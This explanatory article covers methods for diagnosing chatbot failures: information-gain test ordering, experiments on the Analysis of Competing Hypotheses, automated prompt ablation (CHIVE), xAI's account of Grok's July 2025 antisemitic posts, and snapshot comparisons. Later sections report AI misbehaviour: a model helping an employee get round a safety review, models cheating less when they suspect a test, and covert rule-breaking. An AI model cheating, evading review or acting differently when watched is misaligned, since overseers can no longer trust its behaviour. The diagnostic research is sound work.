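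In the invented release, after the investigator has seen the complaints and restored the old prompt, W and S each have a probability of 37%, N has 24%, and the entropy is 1.67 bits. The investigator must now decide whether to try the old snapshot or compare servers next.

Based on the table of likelihoods, the server comparison has a 59% chance of showing that the failure is equal across servers, which would leave 1.31 bits of uncertainty. It has a 41% chance of showing that the failure is concentrated on some servers, which would leave 0.79 bits because it would point strongly to S. The average is 1.10 bits, so the expected gain is 0.58 bits, compared with 0.33 bits for the old snapshot. The investigator in the example therefore ran the tests in a poor order. The order didn't affect the final 90% for W, but comparing servers first is better for an investigator who might run out of time.

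The snapshot test is worth less mainly because each result has a probability of 0.5 if serving (S) is to blame. Once the other test shows that the failure is equal across servers, S is nearly ruled out. The main question is then whether W or N is true, which the snapshot test helps answer well, so its expected gain rises to 0.50 bits. The investigator should therefore recalculate after every result rather than rank all the tests at the beginning.

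*Efficient Test Selection in Active Diagnosis via Entropy Approximation* (2012) applies this approach to finding faults in computer networks. Exact calculation is slow there because so many combinations of faults are possible, so the paper introduces a faster approximation. With four hypotheses, a spreadsheet can handle the exact calculation. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose the questions a language model asks to gather information over several turns, and reports substantial improvements over earlier approaches.

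Information gain takes no account of how long a test takes or what anyone will do with the answer. If comparing servers takes two days and loading the old snapshot takes ten minutes, the investigator should load the snapshot first. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) uses a stricter standard, counting information as valuable only if it changes the output of the analysis. An engineer could go further and ask whether it would change the repair. After three items, the investigator still has to choose between replacing the snapshot (W, 61%) and fixing the machines (S, 34%), so the server comparison matters. A further test to separate P from N would matter much less, because there is less than a 5% chance that either is true.

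### What the numbers hide

All these results depend on likelihoods that someone had to supply, though some can be calculated. Suppose the bot makes a false promise in 5% of conversations. If the old snapshot were just as faulty, the chance of seeing no failures in 45 test conversations would be about 10%, which is the 0.1 in the table under N. After 14 conversations the chance would be 49%, so the same clean result would be far weaker evidence. An investigator who writes "failure absent on the old snapshot" without recording the number of attempts omits the most important figure for judging that evidence.

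Some scores will be guesses, and guesses have known biases. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer describes how people judge an event more probable when examples of it come easily to mind. An engineer who spent last month chasing a server bug will probably find server bugs easy to imagine. Software can also supply numbers that no one has thought about. Valtorta and colleagues' method for converting a matrix automatically starts by giving each cell in a seven-row matrix a likelihood of one seventh, whether the analyst entered a plus or a minus. They stress that this is only a first step for someone to refine.

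Some evidence suggests that rough guesses are good enough. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) took three networks of probabilities for diagnosing liver and bile diseases and added errors to the numbers. Even at the mildest setting, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten. Across 273 networks and 291,200 diagnoses, the average probability given to the correct answer fell surprisingly little.

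This result is less reassuring for someone investigating a single incident. The researchers generated each error independently, so errors in one direction tended to offset errors in the other, whereas an investigator who already suspects the weights may bias every estimate the same way. The test cases also came from the original network, so the list of diseases was always right. Finally, the researchers measured an average over many cases. They give the example of two imaginary systems facing a disease with a 70% chance of being present. One always answers 70%, while the other answers 100% half the time and 40% the other half. Both get the same average score because the second system's errors cancel out over many patients. An engineer investigating one broken chatbot has only one answer, so its error can't be averaged out.

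*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that a likelihood ratio is personal to whoever judged it, so Bayesian theory does not justify a juror in simply adopting an expert's figure. It also argues that an expert who offers a ratio needs to say how uncertain it is. A manager reading an engineer's table is in much the same position as the juror. The engineer can help by reporting the raw results, such as no failures in 45 attempts, which the manager can weigh independently.

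Dependence between pieces of evidence can be harder to spot than it was with the five copied reports. If the investigator uses the same 50 questions for the prompt test and the snapshot test, and those questions rarely trigger the failure, both results will be misleading for the same reason. Valtorta and colleagues point out that a plain ACH matrix cannot represent such a link. They propose adding the shared source as a separate item that both pieces of evidence depend on, and consider this particularly important for rumours and deception.

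Like a count of minuses, the percentages also don't reveal a missing cause, because they always add up to 100. Suppose the release also changed the harness, and the new harness formats conversations in a way that only the new snapshot handles badly. This clash predicts all four results exactly as well as W does. If the investigator adds it with a 10% starting chance and cuts the others to 22.5% each, W ends at 64% and the clash at 29%.

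*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) recommends including a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", from the start. When someone thinks of a new explanation, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the older hypotheses stay the same. In the example, W remains 32 times as probable as S whether or not the clash is on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the 2015 version loses a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian reasoning, that the probabilities will come to agree with the true hypothesis given enough evidence. It also offers a repair. Four pieces of evidence are far too few for that guarantee to matter, so a column for the unknown is still worth keeping.

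If the evidence was unlikely even under the leading hypothesis, the investigator may have missed a cause. Under W, the chance of seeing all four results was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%, which is reasonably high. If the chance under the best hypothesis were one in a thousand, the investigator should look for another explanation before trusting the ranking.

### Checking how much depends on one item

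In Heuer's sixth step, the investigator checks how the conclusion would change if a key piece of evidence were wrong. If the cells contain numbers, they can do this by removing each row in turn and recalculating.

| Row removed | Probability of W | Nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | N, 7% |
| Complaints rose | 87% | N, 10% |
| Old prompt restored | 82% | P, 9% |
| Old snapshot | 56% | N, 38% |
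| Servers compared | 61% | S, 34% |

The conclusion depends mostly on the old snapshot and the server comparison. Without the snapshot, the investigator would have little reason to think anything had changed.

Removing a row is a crude check because it treats the evidence as worthless, when evidence is usually only doubtful. Heuer observes in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* that people tend to accept or reject a report completely. In his example, a report is 75% likely to be true and, if true, makes some event 75% likely. He calculates that the event has only a 56% chance, but that figure is too low if the event could also happen when the report is false, so a full calculation has to include both possibilities.

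Suppose there is a 25% chance that someone set up the snapshot test wrongly, and that a botched test would show no failures half the time whatever the true cause. The likelihood of seeing no failures under W becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, which is 0.8. Under N it becomes 0.2. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 4, and the probability of W falls from 90% to 82%. Before paying to retrain the model, the shop would benefit from having a second engineer repeat the test with fresh questions and record the number of attempts.

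## Whether the method improves judgement

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), Heuer called his method (ACH) "a surprisingly effective, proven process", but nearly all controlled tests of it came later. ACH is one of the best-known "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts rely less on intuition. A 2004 US law made such techniques compulsory in intelligence work, although there was little evidence that they helped. According to Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), intelligence agencies usually believe that the techniques may be imperfect but almost certainly do no harm.

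John Wilcox and David Mandel challenged that belief in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They identified six experiments on ACH and concluded that it does little or nothing overall to improve the quality of judgement and may reduce it. They advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel helped run three of the six experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own work, but other researchers' results are not much more favourable.

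### Confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and overweight evidence for what one already believes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) says an early comparison by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found significant advantages for ACH over less formal approaches. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call the same results mixed because ACH helped Folker's analysts solve one problem but not another.

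Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which they published in a journal as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008). They gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. The possible causes were a crewman ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark of static electricity, and a device planted by the gun captain. The evidence came in four rounds, and after each round the participants divided 100 points among the three causes. Twelve participants used ACH and rated each item against all three causes as they read it. The other twelve read the evidence and rated it at the end.

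The researchers measured bias by checking whether people who favoured a cause also thought that the next round of evidence supported it more strongly. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without, so the method seemed to help novices a great deal, but this compares only seven people with five. Among the experienced analysts, who were less biased to begin with, ACH made no significant difference.

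The participants almost never mistook evidence against a cause for evidence in its favour, getting the direction wrong 14 times out of a possible 984. They were biased in judging how strong the evidence was, which is harder for ACH to fix because the analyst still decides whether an item deserves one minus or two.

Later experiments found no benefit. Whitesmith's 2019 study had 46 participants, including 7 British intelligence staff and 39 staff or students at King's College London, according to a reader's notes on Hypothesis (2024), a web annotation service. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

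Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them ask 6 questions from a list of 24. Half the questions could produce incriminating information and half could help clear the suspect. Some students had learned about ACH, and the others had read general information about biases. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no confirmation bias for ACH to correct. The ACH group also applied the method badly, and only about a third reported using the matrix.

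Professional analysts may be less biased than Heuer supposed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets tasks whose answers showed what kind of evidence they had relied on. About 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% used only supporting evidence, and 15% used only opposing evidence, as ACH recommends. Almost all of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the reliability of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who used only opposing evidence did, and that group had just nine people. The annotator on Hypothesis suggests that analysts may show little bias because Heuer's ideas have already spread through the profession. If so, an experiment today would understate what he achieved, but it would still fairly test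 whether to teach the full procedure now.

The same researchers tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university staff and students. People were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns. Heuer's layout, with the hypotheses across the top, did not have this effect. An investigator could easily swap the rows and columns, but the finding comes from one task with two hypotheses.

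### Reaching the right answer

The cause of the Iowa explosion is still disputed, so that experiment could not show whether ACH made people more accurate. Dhami and colleagues gave their 50 British analysts a problem with a calculable answer. Half took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it, while the others could use any method.

The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. If the attributes are independent, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The table combines the analysts' probability estimates, which the researchers published in 2018, with the researchers' 2019 study of the analysts' written working.

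| Measure | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each tribe's probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total probability given to the four tribes | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each attribute was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
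| Final conclusion agreed with their own working, where the researchers could tell | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Both groups did poorly. The analysts chose the right tribe about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing. Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group as less coherent, meaning that its probabilities broke the rules of arithmetic more badly, and marginally less accurate. Neither the gap in total probability nor the gap in error was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm.

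ACH did make analysts much better at recognising which attributes were informative. But the ACH users who were best at this were no more accurate than the others, whereas in the control group better recognition went with better answers. The researchers suggest the problem is how ACH combines the evidence. An analyst may notice that one attribute matters far more than another, but the scoring rule allows only two degrees of inconsistency and ignores evidence that supports a hypothesis.

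The analysts also departed from the method they had just learned. Only 5 of the 25 counted inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. Only one applied the rating scale consistently across attributes. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, not as Heuer wrote it. The result is still useful to a company deciding whether to send its engineers on such a course.

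A possible objection is that real evidence never comes as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel addressed this in an online experiment with 227 Canadian graduates, who had to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was a police background check, with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with official reliability ratings. Participants first stated what probability each phrase or rating meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude by their own standards.

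ACH brought people no closer to those conclusions. Both groups were far too cautious. Their answers averaged 13 percentage points away from 50%, when their own estimates implied 33 points. The method did not make judgements more repeatable either. On pairs of cases that were mirror images of each other, ACH users' answers differed by 22 points on average, and other people's by 18. When ACH users considered a piece of evidence no better than a coin toss, they still gave it about 30% of the weight of fully reliable evidence, so three worthless informants could almost cancel out one excellent informant. The researchers didn't measure this in the control group, so the error may not be specific to ACH.

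Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin in 2020, in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. It had 147 participants, according to the notes on Hypothesis. The participants treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. This is like counting five copies of one customer's complaint as five pieces of evidence.

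### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

Two simple calculations helped the 50 British analysts more than ACH did. The first adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%. The simplest way to do this is to divide each probability by the total, as in the invented chatbot release. The researchers mainly used a slightly different correction, which cut the average error from 23 points to 15, while simple division would have cut it to 13. After the correction, the difference between the ACH and control groups almost disappeared.

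This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because an analyst who ignored all the evidence and wrote 25% for each tribe would have been wrong by 13.5 points on average. The correction fixed an arithmetical mistake but did not show that the analysts knew much.

The second calculation averaged the corrected estimates of several analysts. Averaging all 50 reduced the error to 9 points, and most of the gain came from the first two or three people. Part of the gain was also mechanical, since averaging enough random guesses would bring the estimate for every tribe close to 25%. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not. The analysts must therefore have had some real information that their individual errors obscured. The experiment used only one problem, so the exact size of the gain may not carry over to others.

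Similar evidence comes from real intelligence work. Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that a classified prediction market, which pooled analysts' estimates and showed them the result, produced substantially more accurate forecasts than the usual methods did on the same questions.

### What the experiments left out

Defenders of structured techniques reply that laboratory tasks give people the hypotheses and the evidence, while in real work they have to find both. Dhami and colleagues accept that their task was unusually neat, but see no reason why ACH should help with a harder problem when it did not help with theirs.

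Their answer is convincing for the scoring, since combining 12 exact percentages should be easier than combining rumours, and ACH did no better with the vaguer evidence about graffiti. The answer is much weaker for the first step, listing the hypotheses. In the tribe experiment, 23 of 25 ACH users and all 25 controls identified every hypothesis because the scenario named them, so the task cannot show whether ACH helps people think of causes they would otherwise miss. The Oklahoma experiments suggest that missed causes are a serious problem.

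Dhami and colleagues mention one small set of tests, by Kretz and others, of whether ACH helps people generate hypotheses. The participants were 27 junior engineers. ACH users did not consistently produce more hypotheses than people using two other techniques, but neither of those techniques was designed for comparing hypotheses, and some participants who were not meant to use ACH already knew it. ACH's first step, generating hypotheses, therefore remains largely untested, and the defenders' reply does not show that this step works.

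Researchers have paid little more attention to how people choose new evidence. The law students chose questions from a prepared list, so they didn't have to invent a test. In the tribe experiment, 18 of the 25 ACH users carried out Heuer's last step, naming future observations to look for. Of their 68 suggestions, 22 could only have supported their conclusion, 19 could only have counted against it, and 27 could have done either. The mix is reasonably balanced, but the researchers did not collect the observations, so nobody knows whether they would have been useful.

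Heuer also meant the matrix to be an audit trail. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their revised matrix, so a manager reading those matrices would have been misled about the analyst's reasons. Dhami and colleagues also found little evidence on whether the matrix helps analysts see where they disagree. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), groups of three students shared an ACH matrix, and bias was weaker in groups whose members started with different views. All the groups used ACH, so the comparison is better evidence for mixed teams than for the matrix.

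### When the investigator can run tests

In all these experiments, people judged a fixed set of evidence or chose questions from a list. None involved a faulty AI system or a language model filling in the matrix, so applying the results to AI failures is an inference.

Unlike an intelligence analyst, who usually cannot repeat events to see what caused them, an engineer can often restore the shop chatbot's old system prompt and ask it the same question 500 times. Such a test can nearly settle the cause, so there is less need to add up weak clues, the part of ACH that performed worst in the experiments. The engineer still has to list the real cause and choose a test whose result would differ if that cause were true, so the list and the choice of test probably matter more than the finished matrix.

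The British analysts were better at recognising useful evidence, which is encouraging here because choosing a test requires a similar skill. But they were rating facts they already had, and designing a test may be harder. Two or three engineers could also estimate the probabilities separately and average them, though this will not help if they have all left out the same cause.

This advice depends on being able to run the tests. If a fault lasted one afternoon and nobody saved the settings, or the investigator can't access the old snapshot, the evidence is as fixed as an intelligence analyst's. The investigator then has to weigh the remaining clues, and ACH's scoring problems matter again.

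## Testing the prompt by removing or rewording parts of it

Prompt ablation means removing or rewording part of a prompt, sampling again, and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, an engineer who suspects the shop's refund instructions caused the false promise can delete them, ask the chatbot the same customer's question many times, and count how often the promise still appears. This takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

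### The procedure

A sound test has six steps.

1. Fix everything except the prompt: the snapshot, the sampling and effort settings, and the harness. If the model's maker releases a new snapshot halfway through, the comparison mixes two changes.
2. Define the behaviour as a question that someone can answer yes or no from one reply, such as "Does the reply promise a refund that the current policy does not allow?" Keep the wording the same throughout.
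3. Sample many replies to the original prompt and record how often the answer is yes. This is the baseline.
4. Change one thing in the prompt.
5. Sample the same number of replies again. Whoever marks them should preferably not know which prompt produced them.
6. Compare the two rates, then return to step 4 with the next suspect.

It also helps to restore the deleted line at the end of the test and check that the failure returns. If it does not, something else changed in the meantime.

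A single reply after an edit is weak evidence of the edit's effect. If the bot makes the false promise half the time, an engineer who deletes a harmless line about opening hours and asks once more has an even chance of getting a correct answer.

The standard error measures how far an observed rate is likely to differ from the true rate by chance. For a true rate p and n replies, it is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 30 replies and a true rate of 50%, it is about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such batches has a standard error of about 13 points, so a fall from 50% to 40% after an edit is only weak evidence that the edit had an effect. With 500 replies in each batch, the standard error of the difference drops to about 3 points.

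Testing an edit takes even more replies when the failure is rare. If the bot fails in 5% of conversations, as in the invented release, a batch of 500 would usually contain about 25 failures before a successful edit and few or none after it.

### An automated version

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which one language model runs such tests on another. The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, ran CHIVE on several open-weight models.

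CHIVE starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and samples 30 replies to each. A stronger model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and rates how unexpected they are. If the rating is high enough and the odd behavior appears in at least 30% of the replies, Opus writes a yes-or-no question to define it, and that question stays fixed. Opus then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one experiment at a time. After each edit, the system samples 30 new replies, or 10 in a cheaper version, and a different model uses the question to mark every reply. Finally, a judging model scores how well the experiments support Opus's explanation.

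In the paper's main example, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When Opus changed the parameter names to a and b and left the rest of the code alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

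Unfamiliar wording of any kind might also explain the result of that edit, by making the model read the code more carefully, so Opus tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the cause seems to be names that suggest a range.

Other investigations found causes that few people would have guessed from the reply:

| What the model did | What the investigator changed | Result |
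|---|---|---|
| Made up a file name for a tool call | Removed a system-prompt rule to respond with "NO other text" | The model pointed out that the file was missing |
| Turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline | Replaced "I'm hooked on being accepted" with "I love being accepted" | The story stayed a comedy |
| Looked up a streamer, "xqc", whom the user had not mentioned | Changed a default value in the description of an unrelated tool | The model stopped looking up that streamer |
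| Gave a wrong explanation of a piece of decompiled code | Removed all the surrounding decompiler output | The wrong explanation remained |

The last row is as useful as the others, because an edit that changes nothing is evidence that the text it removed didn't cause the failure. If the failure persists after every reasonable edit, the investigator should look for the cause in the weights or the deployment. Here the researchers concluded that Gemma had memorised a link between that snippet and the wrong explanation.

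Karvonen and colleagues treat an edit as mattering if it changes the rate by at least 50 points and as not mattering if it changes it by 15 or less, and they leave out changes in between. With 30 replies a side, chance will almost never produce a 50-point change. A finding that an edit does not matter is less reliable, because an edit that truly lowers the rate from 50% to 25% has about a one in five chance of showing a change of 15 points or less. "Does not matter" therefore means only "has no large effect". The 50-point threshold also excludes many failures, since a behaviour that occurs in 30% of replies cannot fall by 50 points. The shop's 5% problem would not pass the first screening.

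The researchers then discarded explanations too vague to predict anything, such as a loose association between the elements of a story and the name of its hero. They had another agent redo each edit from a short description to check that the effect did not depend on the exact words, and about 90% of the results held up. A judging model also flagged edits that had changed more than one thing, which removed roughly another tenth. Some of these extra changes were accidental, since an agent that rewrites a thousand-word conversation to change one detail can easily change another.

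A full investigation cost $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the model under study, so a company could afford to run one on every odd complaint it receives. The researchers expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, and they use only the measured rates as ground truth when they test other methods, including tools for reading a model's internals.

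### Grok in July 2025

The best-known public use of prompt ablation came after Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025. A few days later, xAI published a statement apologising and giving a cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it.

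According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed code upstream of the bot and brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, transcribes a part of the thread in which xAI added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. In the terms used here, that is a deployment fault that produced a bad prompt.

xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the harmful wording, and it named three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. xAI concluded that the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values, and to follow the earlier posts in a thread even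 when they contained hate speech.

This is plausible. In one CHIVE investigation, a model helped an employee get round a safety review, and experiments traced this to a system-prompt line asking it to be "direct, honest, and bold". But xAI's statement doesn't give failure rates, the number of replies or the results of removing each line alone, so a reader can't tell whether one line would have been enough or it took all three.

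The two serious rival explanations were a different prompt change and different model weights. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had edited Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had probably begun quietly using its next model, Grok 4. Click2Houston's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025) quotes Ringer as expecting that a repair would need retraining and that filters and prompt changes would only be "Band-Aids".

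| Evidence | Old lines restored on 7 July | Line published over the 4 July weekend | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst posts came within a day of the 7 July update | Fits | Fits less well | Fits only if a new snapshot went live then |
| Grok repeated an antisemitic trope about Hollywood on 5 July | Counts against | Fits if the line was already live | Fits |
| Grok began one widely shared exchange itself, with no bigotry earlier in the thread | Counts against the lines about matching the post | Fits | Fits |
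| xAI reports that its ablations singled out three of the old lines | Fits | Counts against | Counts against |

The Hollywood post comes from Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). It was much milder than the posts of 8 July, so it does not refute xAI's account of those, but it does suggest that the old lines made an existing tendency worse. The widely shared exchange is an example from the historian Angus Johnston, reported in Ha's TechCrunch article *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* (2025). Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified" because several users in the thread had been arguing against Grok. That is a good objection to the claim, also made by Musk, that Grok was echoing its users, but it does not rule out the line about causing offence as a cause.

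There is less evidence for Ringer's theory. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* describes Grok 4, which Musk presented on 9 July, as unrelated to the 7 July update. The weights could still have contributed without a new snapshot. Suppose Grok had kept producing such posts with all three lines deleted, or the same snapshot had praised Hitler in products that never received the X bot's instructions. Either result would have pointed to the weights, because the lines could not have been the whole cause.

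The best evidence for xAI's account is its own report of the ablations, which nobody outside the company could check. Outsiders could read the prompt xAI published on GitHub, including that weekend's edit, but the lines xAI blamed came in through a separate code path and so probably would not have appeared there. Someone could have tested the three lines in their own system prompt, but without the other instructions, the exact model snapshot and the code that assembled each thread, the result would have been weak evidence either way. That month, a group of US lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask for some of the missing information. Their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) includes questions about bias in the training data and about the tests xAI runs before an update.

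Grok's later behaviour does not settle the matter either. Before the bot returned, xAI had removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system, written a new prompt and promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Any one of these could have stopped the posts.

### When a prompt test misleads

The Grok repair is an extreme case of changing several things at once, but small edits can also have more than one effect. Deleting a paragraph removes its content, shortens the prompt and moves the next paragraph up. To guard against this, an investigator can replace the suspect line with a harmless one of about the same length, or say the same thing in different words. If the failure depends on one particular phrasing, the investigator has found a narrower problem than a bad instruction.

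Testing one line at a time can also miss causes that work together. Suppose the shop's prompt contains the outdated refund policy twice, once in the main text and once in a list of common questions. Deleting either copy leaves the other. Or suppose one line offers late refunds "at the manager's discretion" and another tells the bot to act with a manager's authority, so that both are necessary for the false promise. With invented failure rates, the tests might come out like this:

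| Prompt | Same policy in two places | Two lines that are both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Both lines present | 60% | 60% |
| Line A removed | 58% | 6% |
| Line B removed | 59% | 7% |
| Both removed | 5% | 5% |

In the middle column, an engineer who tries each line separately will conclude that neither matters, though together they cause nearly all the failures. In the right-hand column, an engineer who tries only line A will conclude that it is the only cause. Testing every combination avoids both mistakes, but the number of prompts doubles with each added line. Three suspect lines, as in xAI's case, need 8 versions, and ten need 1,024. Removing all the suspects together first usually takes less work. If the failure stops, the engineer can put them back one by one.

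A replay may also omit text the model originally had. Grok was instructed to follow the thread, so sending it only the last post would test a different situation. According to CBS News, Grok several times acknowledged misidentifying a person and then returned to making antisemitic comments about them, sometimes later in the same conversation. A single message can't reproduce that pattern. Companies also tend to delete offensive posts, as xAI did, so outsiders have to rebuild the threads from screenshots.

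Text that a model looks up while answering is harder to recover because it changes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, recorded an example that xAI explained in mid-July. Grok 4 has no surname, so when asked for it, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. The same question a month earlier would have brought up different pages, so an investigator needs the saved search results as well as the saved prompt.

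The most awkward problem is that some models behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This matters to an investigator only if the suspicion changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

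An earlier experiment on OpenAI's models edited their written reasoning instead of the prompt. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that removing the thought that the situation might be a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A failure seen with real customers may vanish in the laboratory, and the engineer may attribute this to whichever line was missing from the prompt at the time. An edit can also change the behaviour by making the prompt look more artificial, regardless of the edit's content. Replaying real conversations with every tool result and timestamp in place should reduce the risk of such mistakes. So should checking that the original prompt still produces the failure at roughly the rate seen in use. If it does not, comparing edits is pointless until the engineer knows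 why. A failure that does appear in a replay still counts as evidence, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the belief that nothing is real.

### The trigger and what lies behind it

Even a flawless ablation identifies only what triggered a behaviour. In a footnote, Karvonen and colleagues limit their explanations to claims that an experiment on the prompt can test, which excludes the training data that produced the behaviour. Renaming two parameters showed what triggered Gemma's error, but not why Gemma relied on the names. Perhaps most of the random-number functions in its training text did return values between a minimum and a maximum. Perhaps fine-tuning or reinforcement learning favoured quick, confident summaries of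 code over working through the arithmetic. Both explanations predict the same result from renaming the parameters, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

The same is true of Grok. Even if xAI was right about all three lines, telling a chatbot to be blunt and to match the tone of a conversation is not asking it to praise Hitler, so something in the weights must have contributed. Czopek also thought that Grok's training had probably played a part.

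A prompt edit that works can hide a fault in the weights. Soon after Grok 4's release, users noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI's account, quoted by Willison, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction against this. It also put a note beside a related instruction saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). An outsider who ablated the new instruction would have seen the behaviour return and might have concluded that the prompt was the cause, when the instruction was only suppressing a habit the model already had.

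## Comparing versions of a model and models from different makers

Editing the prompt could not show where Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions came from. To learn about the weights, an investigator has to run the same prompt on a different model. Testing an older snapshot of the same model helps to explain why a failure began, while testing another maker's model helps to explain why chatbots have the failure at all.

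### What an old snapshot can show

Suppose the shop's engineer sends the same 500 conversations to the old and new snapshots, using the current system prompt, harness and settings for both. The bot promises a forbidden refund in 3% of replies with the old snapshot and 20% with the new one. Only the weights differed, so the update caused the rise, at least under that prompt.

The engineer should run both snapshots on the same day, because comparing today's replies with replies saved in March would also pick up any change since then in the servers or the harness. Even a clear difference between the snapshots does not show which of the maker's changes caused it, because a new snapshot usually combines many of them. The difference also does not rule out the prompt as a cause of the failure.

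### Changing the weights and the prompt separately

If the shop rewrote its system prompt when it adopted the new snapshot, the engineer has four combinations to test. With invented failure rates, the results might be:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2% | 3% |
| New weights | 4% | 20% |

The new prompt alone adds 1 point to the failure rate and the new weights alone add 2. If the two effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 5%, but it is 20%. The interaction is the part that the separate effects leave unexplained. Writing R for the failure rate of each combination:

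Interaction = R(new weights, new prompt) − R(new weights, old prompt) − R(old weights, new prompt) + R(old weights, old prompt)

Here that is 20 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 15 points, or three quarters of the failures customers now see. Perhaps the new prompt includes an instruction to leave every customer happy, and the new weights follow instructions more literally than the old ones.

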